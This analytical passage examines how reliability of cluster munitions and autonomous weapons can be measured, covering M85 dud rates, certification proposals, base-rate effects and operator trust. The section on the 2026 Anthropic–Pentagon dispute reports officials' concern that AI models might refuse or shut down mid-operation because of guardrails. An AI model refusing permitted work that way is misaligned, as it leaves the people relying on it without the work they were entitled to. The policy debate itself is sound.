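The 1% limit may seem to have failed, but it forced the Pentagon to change its policy openly, because everybody could see that most of the stockpile did not meet it. If the 2008 policy had required "adequately reliable" munitions, officials could have kept the old ones and declared them adequate.

### The M85 in tests and in Lebanon

The M85, an Israeli artillery bomblet, seemed to have a good chance of meeting the standard. It is designed to explode on impact, and if it doesn't, a self-destruct fuze should set it off a few seconds later. British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed that 0.74% would fail. Israel fired M85s in Lebanon in 2006, along with many more older bomblets, so researchers could compare the M85's performance in combat with its test results.

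King, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, worked with Dullum, a scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Østern, of the mine clearance charity Norwegian People's Aid. They studied six M85 strike sites in detail, three of which had enough evidence for a firm estimate. They also analysed Norway's 2006 trials.

| Setting | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian test range, lower propellant charge | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
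| Norwegian test range, higher propellant charge | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Lebanon, site CBU 804 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, site CBU 805 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, site CBU 601 Alpha | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The failure rate in Lebanon was about ten times the Norwegian average of 1.11%. The clearance team searched the surface and the top 20 centimetres of soil for duds. They worked out how many bomblets had landed from the spent parts of artillery shells, each of which had carried 49. They left out shells that had hit the ground unopened or had opened too low, because these were poor evidence of how reliable the bomblets themselves were. The distinction makes no difference to civilians, and with those shells included, the rate at CBU 601 Alpha would have been 25%.

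The study has weaknesses. Norway's government paid for it while leading the treaty campaign. Some critics argued that nobody could calculate a failure rate without Israel's figures for shells fired, which its military had not released. Counting shell remains solves this problem for individual sites, but not for the whole war. King and colleagues concede that they could only sample places where somebody had reported unexploded bomblets, so they would have missed strikes that left no duds. This could inflate the average failure rate, but it can hardly explain the whole gap. If bomblets failed independently at the Norwegian rate, fewer than one shell in 50,000 would leave six or more duds, as the one at CBU 601 Alpha did. Switzerland argued that its modified M85s differed from the Israeli ones. King and colleagues replied that small design changes would not affect most causes of failure.

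Less systematic evidence from Iraq also suggests that the M85 failed more often than the 0.74% figure implied. British forces fired 102,802 M85s there, which at that rate would have left about 760 duds. A Norwegian disposal expert who worked in the area recalled finding two to four per shell, which would mean between 4,000 and 8,000. Human Rights Watch concluded that the promise of a low failure rate had "lulled" British forces into taking less care with the weapon. If so, the false figure itself did harm by making them trust the weapon too much.

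### Why the tests were misleading

The Norwegian trials gave little evidence about the self-destruct mechanism, the feature that was supposed to make the M85 acceptable. The testers fired 9,408 bomblets and carefully recorded the time and place of each explosion with acoustic and optical sensors. But the bomblets landed on flat, hard gravel, where an impact fuze works well, so the self-destruct mechanism was needed only 35 times. It failed in nine of them. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%.

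The result also depended on the propellant charge. A larger charge makes the shell spin faster, which puts more strain on the bomblets as they leave it. The M85 passed a 1% standard at the lower charge and failed at the higher one. Norway fired two-thirds of the bomblets at the lower charge. If it had fired nine-tenths at that charge, the expected average failure rate would have been about 0.98%, and the same bomblet would have passed. The British Ministry of Defence had reported a 1.9% failure rate by averaging even less similar results, 2.3% from a field trial and 0.74% from acceptance tests.

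The trials in Norway were also a poor guide to how the bomblets would fail in Lebanon. A bomblet arms itself as it falls, and one that never arms cannot explode on impact or self-destruct. Only nine of the 104 duds in Norway were armed, compared with about half of those in Lebanon. King and colleagues attribute the failures to damage in flight, faulty components, age, human error and ground conditions. They consider conditions in Lebanon fairly favourable. Soft ground or dense vegetation would probably have led to more duds.

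The failure rate also depends on which duds are counted. The manufacturer claimed a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which counted only armed duds. By that definition, the rate in Lebanon was about 5%. The US export law likewise limits unexploded ordnance "after arming". If that phrase excludes bomblets that never armed, the rate for the Norwegian sample would be about 0.1%, far below the limit. Yet unarmed duds can be dangerous. When Norwegian scientists put 93 unarmed M85 duds in cement mixers to imitate rough handling and transport, 18 exploded, although the scientists had expected none to.

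### Design features instead of a failure rate

The treaty that negotiators adopted in Dublin in May 2008 has no failure rate. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans cluster munitions but leaves out of its definition any munition that has all of these features:

- fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- submunitions that each weigh more than four kilograms;
- submunitions that are each designed to detect and engage a single target object;
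- an electronic self-destruct mechanism in each submunition;
- an electronic self-deactivating feature in each submunition.

An inspector can count the submunitions, weigh them and look for the electronic parts without firing anything. Judging what a submunition can detect would take design documents or a demonstration, but not thousands of test firings. An M85 shell fails on number and weight alone, since it holds 49 bomblets of about 300 grams each.

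The convention's limit on the number of submunitions also caps the number of duds, even when nobody knows the true failure rate, so it does not depend on a manufacturer's test results. If every submunition in an exempt munition failed, there would be at most nine duds. One rocket of a common American type carries 644 submunitions, so even at a 1% failure rate it would leave six or seven duds.

This approach has drawbacks. The features are proxies, so a munition can have all five and still perform badly. A more reliable design with twelve submunitions would remain illegal, whereas a performance standard would allow it. Lithuania made a related argument in 2024, when it gave notice that it was leaving the convention and cited significant advances in the technology. In its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) of the M85 study, Norwegian People's Aid denied that any new cluster munition changes the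 study's main conclusions, or that any submunition can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. It added that so many bomblets were fired in southern Lebanon that even a 1% rate would have left roughly 40,000 duds there. The convention also binds only the states that join it, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined.

The State Department's 2008 answers give the German SMArt 155 artillery shell as an example of a weapon that the convention exempts. After a person fires the shell, each submunition finds and attacks a vehicle by itself, so it arguably fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. The single-target feature can therefore reduce the danger from duds and wide-area attacks while leaving the choice of target to a machine. Negotiators on autonomous weapons could not simply borrow the 2008 list, because they would need features that bear on control.

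### Duds and failures of control

King and colleagues could contradict the official figures because a dud stays where it fell until somebody moves it. People who disagree about policy can still agree that a dud is there, and the shell parts nearby indicate how many bomblets arrived with it. But this evidence came only after a war, and collecting it required trained teams with access to the ground.

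A failure of human control may leave no evidence. If an officer launches a radar-hunting munition only because a screen flashed, and it happens to hit an enemy radar, the attack will be recorded as a success. Another officer might understand the weapon thoroughly and check the area carefully, and the munition might still kill a driver who turned onto a nearby road a minute before the strike. An analyst who counted bad strikes as failures of control would misjudge both cases.

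Even the bad strikes would be harder to investigate than duds, which can be examined because they did not explode. A munition that hits the wrong object destroys its seeker and much of the target, so investigators may be unable to tell whether the software misidentified the object, the enemy used a decoy, or the officer chose a bad area to search. Data sent back before impact would help, although a log of what the officer saw and pressed would not establish what the officer understood. The US Senate committee's draft would require the military to keep such records.

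The comparison works better for limits on use. If a munition searches for 40 minutes under a 30-minute limit, the violation is as clear as a bomblet's failure to explode, provided that someone outside the chain of command can check the search time. The same is true if it leaves the permitted area or attacks more targets than the commander allowed. The main obstacle with these limits is access to the data, as it was with Israel's firing records.

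Error rates are a harder case. Engineers can replay recorded sensor data through a seeker's software many times without firing anything, which they could not do with the M85's mechanical fuze. That should make some kinds of testing far cheaper. But the M85's performance fell tenfold because of causes such as spin, wear and terrain, without an enemy trying to make it fail. An air-defence crew that knows a munition is homing in on its radar will try to deceive it. The gap between trials and combat could therefore be wider for an autonomous weapon than for the bomblet, and without duds on the ground it might take longer to notice.

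## Is a sufficiently reliable weapon under human control?

Even if testers overcame these difficulties and could measure how often an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong thing, it would still be unclear whether a low enough error rate puts the weapon under human control or makes human control unnecessary. Mary Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, leans towards the second answer. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she calls meaningful human control an "illusory concept" and proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. People would decide in advance which targets a weapon may attack and under what conditions. Before anyone used it, its makers and the armed forces that buy it would have to prove that it does the job better than a person.

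### Certification instead of control

Cummings starts with two cases where American forces hit the wrong target. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a satellite-guided US bomb struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. Planners had meant to destroy a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA gave the Air Force the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and nobody caught the error in review.

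Five years earlier, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on a US radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters did not know this. One government investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

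People chose the target and released the weapon in both attacks, so both would have complied with a rule that required only a human decision. According to Cummings, the important difference is how uncertain each situation was. The warehouse was a fixed target, and teams of analysts usually plan such attacks days or weeks ahead. The helicopters were moving, unidentified and possibly hostile, and the pilots had little time. People under such pressure tend to overlook relevant information, and even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react.

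Cummings thinks that machines already do better than pilots against fixed, well-mapped targets. A Tomahawk cruise missile can fly more than 1,000 miles and strike within metres of its aim point, using digital terrain maps and no machine learning. For Cummings, the decision that matters is the approval of the target. The pilot who would otherwise bomb the same building neither chose it nor authorised the attack, so in her view replacing the pilot with a missile gives up very little control.

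Her scheme therefore has two layers of target identification. At the strategic layer, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate and specifies the conditions under which it remains so. At the design layer, the weapon must be able to find and attack that target "with better than human odds". For moving or unexpected targets, it would have to prove significantly better than people in similar circumstances at identifying the target, responding to events and following the rules of engagement. If a weapon passed that test, Cummings argues, armed forces would be obliged to use it.

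This standard supplies a cut-off without requiring diplomats to agree on a number. But it needs a measurement of human performance, and the Black Hawk accident shows only that pilots can make this mistake, not how often they do. The result would also depend on which people the testers chose for comparison. A weapon might make fewer mistakes than a tired pilot with ten seconds to decide, but more than a rested one with a minute. Even if weapon and pilot made mistakes equally often, the mistakes could follow different patterns, because a pilot's misjudgement affects one engagement, while a software flaw is present in every copy of the weapon until somebody corrects it.

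Another limit is that a test of the weapon would have recorded the embassy bombing as a success, because the bomb went where its crew sent it. Cummings wants strict criteria at the strategic layer too, but her measurable standard applies only to the design layer. Although the Tomahawk is her best example of a certified weapon, a person picks the building it hits, so its accuracy is weak evidence that weapons which select their own targets could pass certification. Cummings acknowledged in 2019 that they could not, and expected no change in the near term.

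### Computer vision since 2019

She was pessimistic because of the state of computer vision. She described image-recognition networks that could name a school bus, a scooter or a fire engine in a normal position but failed when the same vehicle lay on its side, as vehicles on a battlefield often do. The US military had worked on automated target recognition for more than 20 years, and its systems still raised too many false alarms.

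Those examples are now out of date. Developers train recognition models on far more images, with much greater variety, and the models are much better at recognizing objects from odd angles and in unfamiliar scenes. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities. Partially autonomous weapons are in use in Ukraine. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) discuss "last mile targeting", in which software helps a weapon finish its attack, for example after it has lost contact with its operator.

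Cummings was concerned that engineers could not predict when a network would misidentify something, and that an enemy could learn to provoke such mistakes. These concerns have held up better than her pictures of buses. Higher average accuracy does not remove either problem. In an interview broadcast by WBUR (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI models still have "a basic unpredictability" that developers have not solved. A much better classifier might now meet Cummings's standard for some moving targets, but someone would still have to show this for each target and place.

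### Reliable at what, where and for whom

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, the ethicist Nathan Wood argues that testers should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a given task when a particular user operates it, rather than treat reliability as a property of the weapon alone.

In the simplest sense, a rifle is reliable if it rarely jams. It will jam less in a laboratory than in the field, and in the field it may jam more in a tropical forest than in a temperate one, more still in a swamp, and most in a sandy desert. A sandstorm can make a good rifle unreliable within an hour. Reliability also depends on the user. A trained marine will keep sand out of the breech, and the marine's rifle may jam less in the desert than a novice's does in the laboratory. A single score between 0 and 1 would hide these differences and could give soldiers false confidence.

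Wood's other example is closer to an autonomous weapon. An anti-radiation missile generally locks on to the strongest radio source within its field of view and cannot tell civilian transmitters from military ones. If a commander fires it into an area with both, it may well destroy a civilian one. Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour. The missile has followed its rules exactly, and the fault lies with whoever used it there.

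If a tester defined success as hitting the strongest radar source, this missile could score 99% on an empty range. Near a civilian airport, the same score might mean that the missile almost never missed the airport's radar. The score would be accurate in both places, but it would not reassure a commander who knew how the tester had defined success.

Wood goes further and argues that a system must be predictable to count as reliable. Since predictability depends on who is predicting, reliability would then also depend on the user. This departs from the usual engineering definition, which treats reliability and predictability as separate properties. The claim makes more sense if it concerns the reliability of a weapon's use, meaning how often a given crew achieves what it intended. Wood suggests that this may be the more appropriate measure.

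Unlike Cummings, Wood rejects a direct comparison of machine and human, because a machine in the field depends on people to maintain it, load it, fix its software and respond when the enemy jams it. The fair comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones. A trial of this kind would be harder to run because it involves whole teams, but its results would be a better guide to what would happen in a war.

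If reliability depends this much on circumstances, people could blame every bad strike on the wrong place or a careless crew, and no result would ever count against the weapon, to the benefit of manufacturers. Stating in advance the tasks, places and users for which an error rate is supposed to hold would prevent this. A failure within those conditions would then be evidence that the weapon is unreliable, and a commander who launched it outside them would be responsible for that decision.

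Wood's argument works against a single reliability score, but not against a set of scores that each apply only under stated conditions. Cummings already proposes a rough version of such a set when she accepts the Tomahawk only for static, mapped targets. A finer version would take a lot of work, because each combination of task, place and crew would need its own evidence.

### What 95% accuracy means in different places

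A weapon with the same error rates everywhere would still be far more dangerous in some places than in others. Suppose a weapon's software examines everyone its camera sees and flags those it classifies as lawful targets. It flags 95% of the people who are lawful targets (its sensitivity) and passes over 95% of those who are not (its specificity). Most people would call this weapon 95% accurate, but that does not mean that 95% of the people it flags are lawful targets.

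That assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose the weapon scans 10,000 people, 100 (1%) of whom are lawful targets. It flags 95 of those targets, but it also flags 495 (5%) of the other 9,900 people. Only about 16% of the 590 people flagged are lawful targets. If the weapon attacked everyone it flagged, it would wrongly attack about five people for every lawful target it attacked.

The general formula is *sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)], where *s* is the sensitivity, *c* is the specificity and *p* is the base rate, the share of people who are lawful targets. The base rate depends on where and when somebody uses the weapon, not on the weapon itself.

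| Lawful targets among the people seen | Lawful targets among the people flagged | Others flagged for every 100 lawful targets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 5,258 |
| 1% | 16% | 521 |
| 10% | 68% | 47 |
| 50% | 95% | 5 |
| 90% | 99.4% | Fewer than 1 |

The top row could describe a town with a few fighters in it, and the bottom row an enemy trench. The software and its test results are the same in both.

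Overall accuracy is a particularly poor basis for a threshold. If 1% of people are lawful targets, a machine that never flagged anybody would be right 99% of the time. It would pass a 95% threshold and score better than the weapon in the example without being able to recognise a single target.

Setting separate limits on the two kinds of error would be an improvement, but the right limits would still depend on where the weapon is used. With a 1% base rate, raising sensitivity from 95% to 100% only increases the share of flagged people who are lawful targets from 16% to about 17%. To reach 95%, engineers would have to cut false alarms from one in 20 people who are not lawful targets to about one in 2,000. At a base rate of 0.1%, they would have to cut them to about one in 20,000, while at 50% the original weapon already reaches 95%.

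A second check helps a good deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. In the 1% case, a second classifier with the same error rates would raise the share from 16% to about 78%. But two programs trained on similar pictures are likely to misclassify the same things, such as a farmer carrying a long tool. Human operators who make the second check may rely too heavily on the machine's output.

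The calculation also requires a known base rate. Commanders seldom have a count of fighters and civilians in an area, and the proportion can change within an hour, for example when a market opens or fighters leave. The error rates may also shift, for the reasons Wood gives. A certificate could address uncertainty about the base rate by requiring evidence that lawful targets make up at least a certain share of what the weapon will encounter. That condition would restrict use in towns more than any plausible improvement in the software would.

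Whether it is worse to miss a real target or to fire at a false one also depends on where the weapon is used. If a missile defence system fails to engage an incoming missile, the people it protects may die, whereas firing at harmless debris may only waste an interceptor. In a town, a false alarm may kill a civilian, while a missed fighter may get another chance to attack. A single threshold for both settings would be too lax about false alarms in the town or too strict about them in missile defence.

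### What the 2026 claims about reliability rest on

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made the reliability of AI in weapons a public issue. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon, including on classified networks, under terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose. On 26 February, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, but wrote that today's frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models) are "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

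The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut the company out of military contracts. Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, and a month later an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel one by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November.

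Amodei's statement gives no error rate and does not name a task on which the models fall short. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) explains the company's reasons in more detail. It states that Anthropic has never trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and is not confident that Claude would work reliably or safely there. It adds that models like Claude can confidently provide false information, and that they generate answers by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses.

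The lack of testing is a good reason to withhold a certificate, particularly if makers carry the burden of proof, as Cummings thinks they should. But it shows only that nobody knows how reliable Claude would be in a weapon, not that Claude is unreliable. It also leaves open what test result would change Anthropic's mind. Amodei says that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability and that the Pentagon did not accept, so the two sides never agreed on a test.

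The variation between answers is harder to interpret, because two differently worded answers may both identify the same vehicle correctly, and engineers can make a model's output more repeatable without making it more accurate. For a weapon, the useful figure would be how often the variation changes what the weapon attacks.

Pentagon officials also talked about reliability, but they meant that an AI supplier and its models would not fail or refuse during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wanted "a reliable, steady partner" that would not "wig out in the middle", according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) reported his fear that an outage, a guardrail or a refusal could leave troops at risk during a fight. The appeals court's majority took this concern seriously and wrote of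 "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

Anthropic worried about how often a model would do the wrong thing, while the Pentagon worried about how often it would fail to act. Reducing one kind of failure can increase the other. For example, software that stops an attack whenever the target is uncertain will hit fewer civilians but also abandon more attacks that the commander wanted. A "reliability" threshold that doesn't specify which kind of failure it measures could lead designers to make the software either more cautious or less.

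Michael defended autonomy with two examples rather than error rates. In the first, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. An operator might be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at, and Michael considered an autonomous response low-risk because it would take place in space against an attacking object. In the second, a laser protects sleeping soldiers by shooting down drones. Both are favourable cases in the table's sense because most of what the weapon detects would be a lawful target, though a laser near a civilian airfield would need more care. They give little support to using the same models to pick out fighters in a town.

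The negotiators seem to have recognised that a model might be reliable enough for one task and not for another. By Michael's account, Anthropic offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile scenario and for drone swarms, and he replied that exceptions would not work because nobody could predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his version. If it is roughly right, the two sides disagreed about the default for tasks nobody had yet considered. A published error rate would also not have resolved what officials told reporters was the real issue, which was whether a private company could dictate how the government uses technology in war (Michigan Public, 2026).

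Wood and colleagues, writing in the same month as Amodei, warn against making arguments of this kind about "AI" in general. They survey military systems from logistics software to drone swarms and point out that criticism of one type often does not apply to another. Their warning applies to both parties here. The phrase "frontier AI systems" in "fully autonomous weapons" covers both a language model that directs a swarm over a city and one that helps a laser follow a drone, and "all lawful uses" covers even more.

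OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the day after Amodei's refusal. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company's technology will not direct autonomous weapons. To ensure this, OpenAI relies mainly on keeping its models in the cloud, under its own safety software, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The contract's exclusion is narrower, forbidding the system to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The Pentagon's directive requires only appropriate levels of human judgement, so how much the clause forbids depends on how officials read the directive. The contract also cites the directive's requirement for rigorous testing in realistic environments, which has no pass mark.

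Companies could hardly cite an official test of model reliability, because the Pentagon had been slow to provide one. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) described directives on how to test the reliability of AI models as "long-awaited". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) has since urged the Pentagon to modernise its testing instead of gutting it, and to set clear minimum requirements for new capabilities. Until it does, anyone who says a model is or isn't reliable enough is mostly giving their own judgement, which may be well informed but which nobody else can check against a standard.

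### Who decided, and who answers for a death

In the WBUR interview, Amodei raised a second concern, about oversight, that better reliability would not remove. He said a large army of drones might have no human soldiers to decide whom to shoot at, and that people would need to discuss who oversees such a force.

Imagine a radar-hunting munition that has carried out a thousand attacks, all on enemy military radars. When the officer launched the latest attack, he or she did not know whether there was a radar in the area. The munition found one and killed the radar's crew. The attack was lawful and the munition's record is still perfect, yet it is hard to say who decided that these people should die. The officer chose an area, engineers chose which signals the seeker responds to, and an official approved the design.

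Wood would reply that soldiers have never had to choose each victim. Once artillery crews start shelling an enemy trench, they make no further judgement about the people in it. Wood suggests that a fully autonomous system could clear the same trench without supervision if commanders restricted it to that position and a short period. The argument is persuasive for a trench, where nearly everyone is a lawful target, but less so where the machine has to make distinctions that the people who launched it did not make.

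The objection is stronger when the weapon kills the wrong person. Suppose officials certified the munition expecting one attack in a thousand to hit the wrong object, and one of those errors kills a bus driver. The death is within the expected error rate. The maker delivered what it promised, the officials had good evidence, and the officer respected every condition, so they can all truthfully say they did their jobs. A soldier who shot the driver would at least have to explain why. The Delft philosophers' tracing condition requires a person who can answer for the system, and an error rate, however low, does not provide one.

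Cummings replies that human control often fails to provide a responsible person too. When an investigation finds 130 errors behind one accident, so many people share the blame that it may fall on nobody. She considers the line of accountability in the embassy case "quite clear", because the mistake occurred in approving the target, and humans would still approve a certified weapon's targets. She also wants to end the policy of indemnifying US arms manufacturers against battlefield accidents, so that both they and the military would answer for a weapon's safety. Finally, she argues that if a machine did kill fewer people by mistake, requiring a human decision would lead to more deaths.

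Existing law already applies to some of these people. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a war crime committed with AI is still a war crime, and that members of the US military, and even Anthropic employees, could be prosecuted for grave crimes. But criminal law is mainly suited to deliberate or reckless conduct. The bus driver's death would probably involve neither, because certification is meant to show that everyone took care.

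Making manufacturers liable would fill part of this gap. A court can order a manufacturer to pay for a death without finding anyone at fault, and the prospect of paying gives manufacturers a reason to improve the weapon. But a manufacturer sued after an accident would cite the certificate as proof that it had met the required standard. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the certificate protects the manufacturer from liability or only permits the sale.

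How well these answers work depends on why accountability matters. If its purpose is to prevent future deaths and compensate victims, certification with strict liability might serve better than a pilot who has ten seconds to decide. If it matters because the people a weapon attacks are owed a decision by someone who has considered their situation, even a flawless machine falls short. More weapons testing cannot settle this disagreement, because the two sides could accept every test result and still disagree about why accountability matters.

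Cummings's proposal is therefore best understood as an alternative to control during an attack, with some human control kept at the approval stage. An officer could still fire a reliable weapon whenever a light comes on. To prevent that, a certificate would have to set a duty for the commander as well as requirements for the weapon. Before each launch, the commander would have to confirm that the place, the likely targets and the crew match the conditions under which the weapon passed its tests, and would be held accountable if that judgement was careless. The bus driver's family would then have someone to question. This duty would work only if the commander understood the conditions and knew enough about the area to tell whether they held.

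## Can operators' understanding and trust be measured?

To confirm that an attack falls within the conditions under which a weapon passed its tests, a commander has to know how the weapon behaves and what is happening in the area. Examiners can test both kinds of knowledge, much as aviation authorities test pilots. They can also measure trust, but a higher trust score is not always better, so a pass mark would be hard to interpret.

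Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, divides effective control of an autonomous system into the operator's ability to predict what the system will do in its surroundings, including when it will fail, and the ability to correct it when it goes wrong. The operator of a radar-hunting munition with no radio link can't correct it after launch and has to rely on prediction alone.

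### Predicting what the weapon will do

The most direct test of understanding is to describe a situation, ask the officer what the munition will do, and compare the answer with a simulation or a live trial. Suppose the search area contains an enemy radar that is switched off and a civilian airport radar that is switched on. The officer might expect the munition to circle until the enemy radar comes on. If it would attack the airport instead, the test can reveal the mistake before the officer uses the munition in combat.

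An officer's score depends largely on which situations the exam includes. If the munition attacks an enemy radar in 95 of 100 routine scenarios, an officer who always predicts this will score 95% without being able to foresee any of the other five, which matter most. A useful exam would therefore consist mainly of unusual cases, such as decoys, civilian transmitters and radars that switch off during an attack. But the score would then depend on how hard the examiners made the exam, and it would not measure the share of real attacks that the officer would foresee.

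An officer can also be right by luck, and would still get full marks on an exam that scored only the answers. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a soldier in a tank who is aiming at a building when a data feed shows civilians walking in front of it. The enemy has faked the feed, but by coincidence civilians really are there. The soldier's belief is true, and there was good reason to rely on the feed, yet the soldier would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty.

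Devitt discusses a remedy from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if their belief would change when the fact changed. Examiners can apply this by setting pairs of scenarios that differ in a single fact. If the munition behaves differently when the airport radar is on than when it is off, but an officer predicts the same behavior in both cases, the officer has missed something important about its seeker. Paired questions are harder to pass by luck, although they test only the facts the examiners thought to vary.

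The results also go out of date. In the UNIDIR study *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) warns that operators will need additional training for systems that continue to learn after delivery. The same applies to ordinary software updates. If engineers change how the seeker handles weak signals, an officer who passed the exam last month may confidently predict the old behaviour.

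### Freezing the simulation

An officer may understand the munition perfectly but have a poor idea of what is happening around it. Psychologists call this second kind of knowledge situation awareness. The best-known way to measure it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which the American engineer Mica Endsley developed in the late 1980s. An operator works through a simulated mission until the simulation freezes at an unpredictable moment. The screens go blank, and the examiner asks a few questions, then compares the answers with the simulator's record of that moment.

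The questions cover three levels. For our munition, an examiner might ask where it is now (perception), which of the transmitters below it are military (comprehension), and whether it will come within range of the airport in the next two minutes (projection). An operator who can answer only the first kind knows where the munition is but doesn't understand the situation.

One complaint is that blanking the screen turns the method into a memory test, since operators who can look up a position in half a second have little reason to memorise it. A more serious limitation is that the examiner must know the true situation to score the answers, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible in a war. The test can therefore show that an officer can keep track of a busy area, but not that the officer did so before a particular attack.

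The questions may also fail to measure some of what people want from an operator. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey asks for "active cognitive participation in the attack" as well as full awareness of the target area. Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose demand for full awareness Horowitz and Scharre rejected. An operator could answer every question correctly and still approve each target out of habit. To detect that, examiners would have to watch what the operator does when the machine is wrong.

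### Asking people how much they trust a machine

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. The Trust of Automated Systems Test, which Heather Wojton and colleagues published in 2020, was designed for military testing. Users rate their agreement with nine statements on a seven-point scale. Some statements concern performance, such as whether the system behaves consistently, and others concern understanding, such as whether the user knows the system's limitations.

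The test is quick and cheap, and a manufacturer can learn from low scores that crews will refuse to use its product. But the questions about understanding measure only whether people think they understand. An officer who doesn't know that a munition might attack a civilian radar can sincerely agree that the munition's limitations are clear.

Other questionnaires are less specific. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked people whether they found AI exciting, sinister or dangerous, and whether it was on balance more accurate than humans. The answers describe attitudes to AI in general, and someone who views AI very positively may still have good reasons to distrust a particular seeker.

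Researchers can instead observe reliance, meaning how far people let the machine decide. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), 400 online participants either let a drone choose where to go or took over its controls, and they also rated their trust in it.

The two kinds of measure are related but don't always agree. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), when participants rated their trust one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. But some participants wanted to oversee the system even though they trusted it, and others were willing to delegate fully despite low trust. Participants who saw information as a graph they could inspect were willing to delegate more, but there was no reliable evidence that their delegation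 matched their trust any better.

This casts doubt on the argument that explainable weapons will be under better control. An explanation may help an officer notice a mistake or only make the officer more comfortable. Puscas also warns that displays meant to explain an AI system make the interface more complex, which can compromise control.

### Why a minimum trust score would be a mistake

Trust is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that people rely on a machine when it is right and not when it is wrong. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets to each of two officers, and 900 of the recommendations are correct. The first officer trusts the system completely. The second accepts 95% of the correct recommendations and rejects 80% of the incorrect ones.

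| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice (900) | Justified reliance: first officer 900, second officer 855 | Under-reliance: first officer 0, second officer 45 |
| Incorrect advice (100) | Over-reliance: first officer 100, second officer 20 | Justified rejection: first officer 0, second officer 80 |

The first officer accepts every recommendation and makes the right decision 900 times. The second accepts 87.5% of them and is right 935 times. If the military required officers to accept at least 90%, or to report a level of trust that usually goes with that rate, it would pass the first officer and fail the second.

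The difference grows when the system gets worse. If enemy decoys reduce the share of correct recommendations to 60%, the first officer still accepts all of them and is wrong 400 times. The second, whose ability to tell good advice from bad is unchanged, accepts 65% and is wrong 110 times. In practice the decoys might fool the second officer too, but only that officer relies on the system less as it gets worse.

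A threshold would therefore need at least two numbers, the share of correct advice that officers accept and the share of incorrect advice that they reject. The right balance between them depends on where the system is used, as it does for misses and false alarms in a weapon's own software.

With an autonomous weapon, nobody accepts or rejects individual targets, so the table has to describe the decision to launch. Examiners could give officers some situations that suit the weapon and some that don't, and count how often they launch in each kind. The two mistakes would be launching where the weapon would fail and refusing to launch where it would work well.

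### Experiments on automation bias

Most experiments on automation bias concern software that gives advice. In an early one by Cummings, which Sharkey cites, people supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight with a computer's help. Their accuracy fell significantly when the computer recommended a single solution for them to approve and that solution was wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

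Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more willing to follow a machine without making them better at spotting its errors. The evidence is indirect, because nobody gave the participants a course and people who know more about AI also differ in other ways. The estimate for the most knowledgeable group is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

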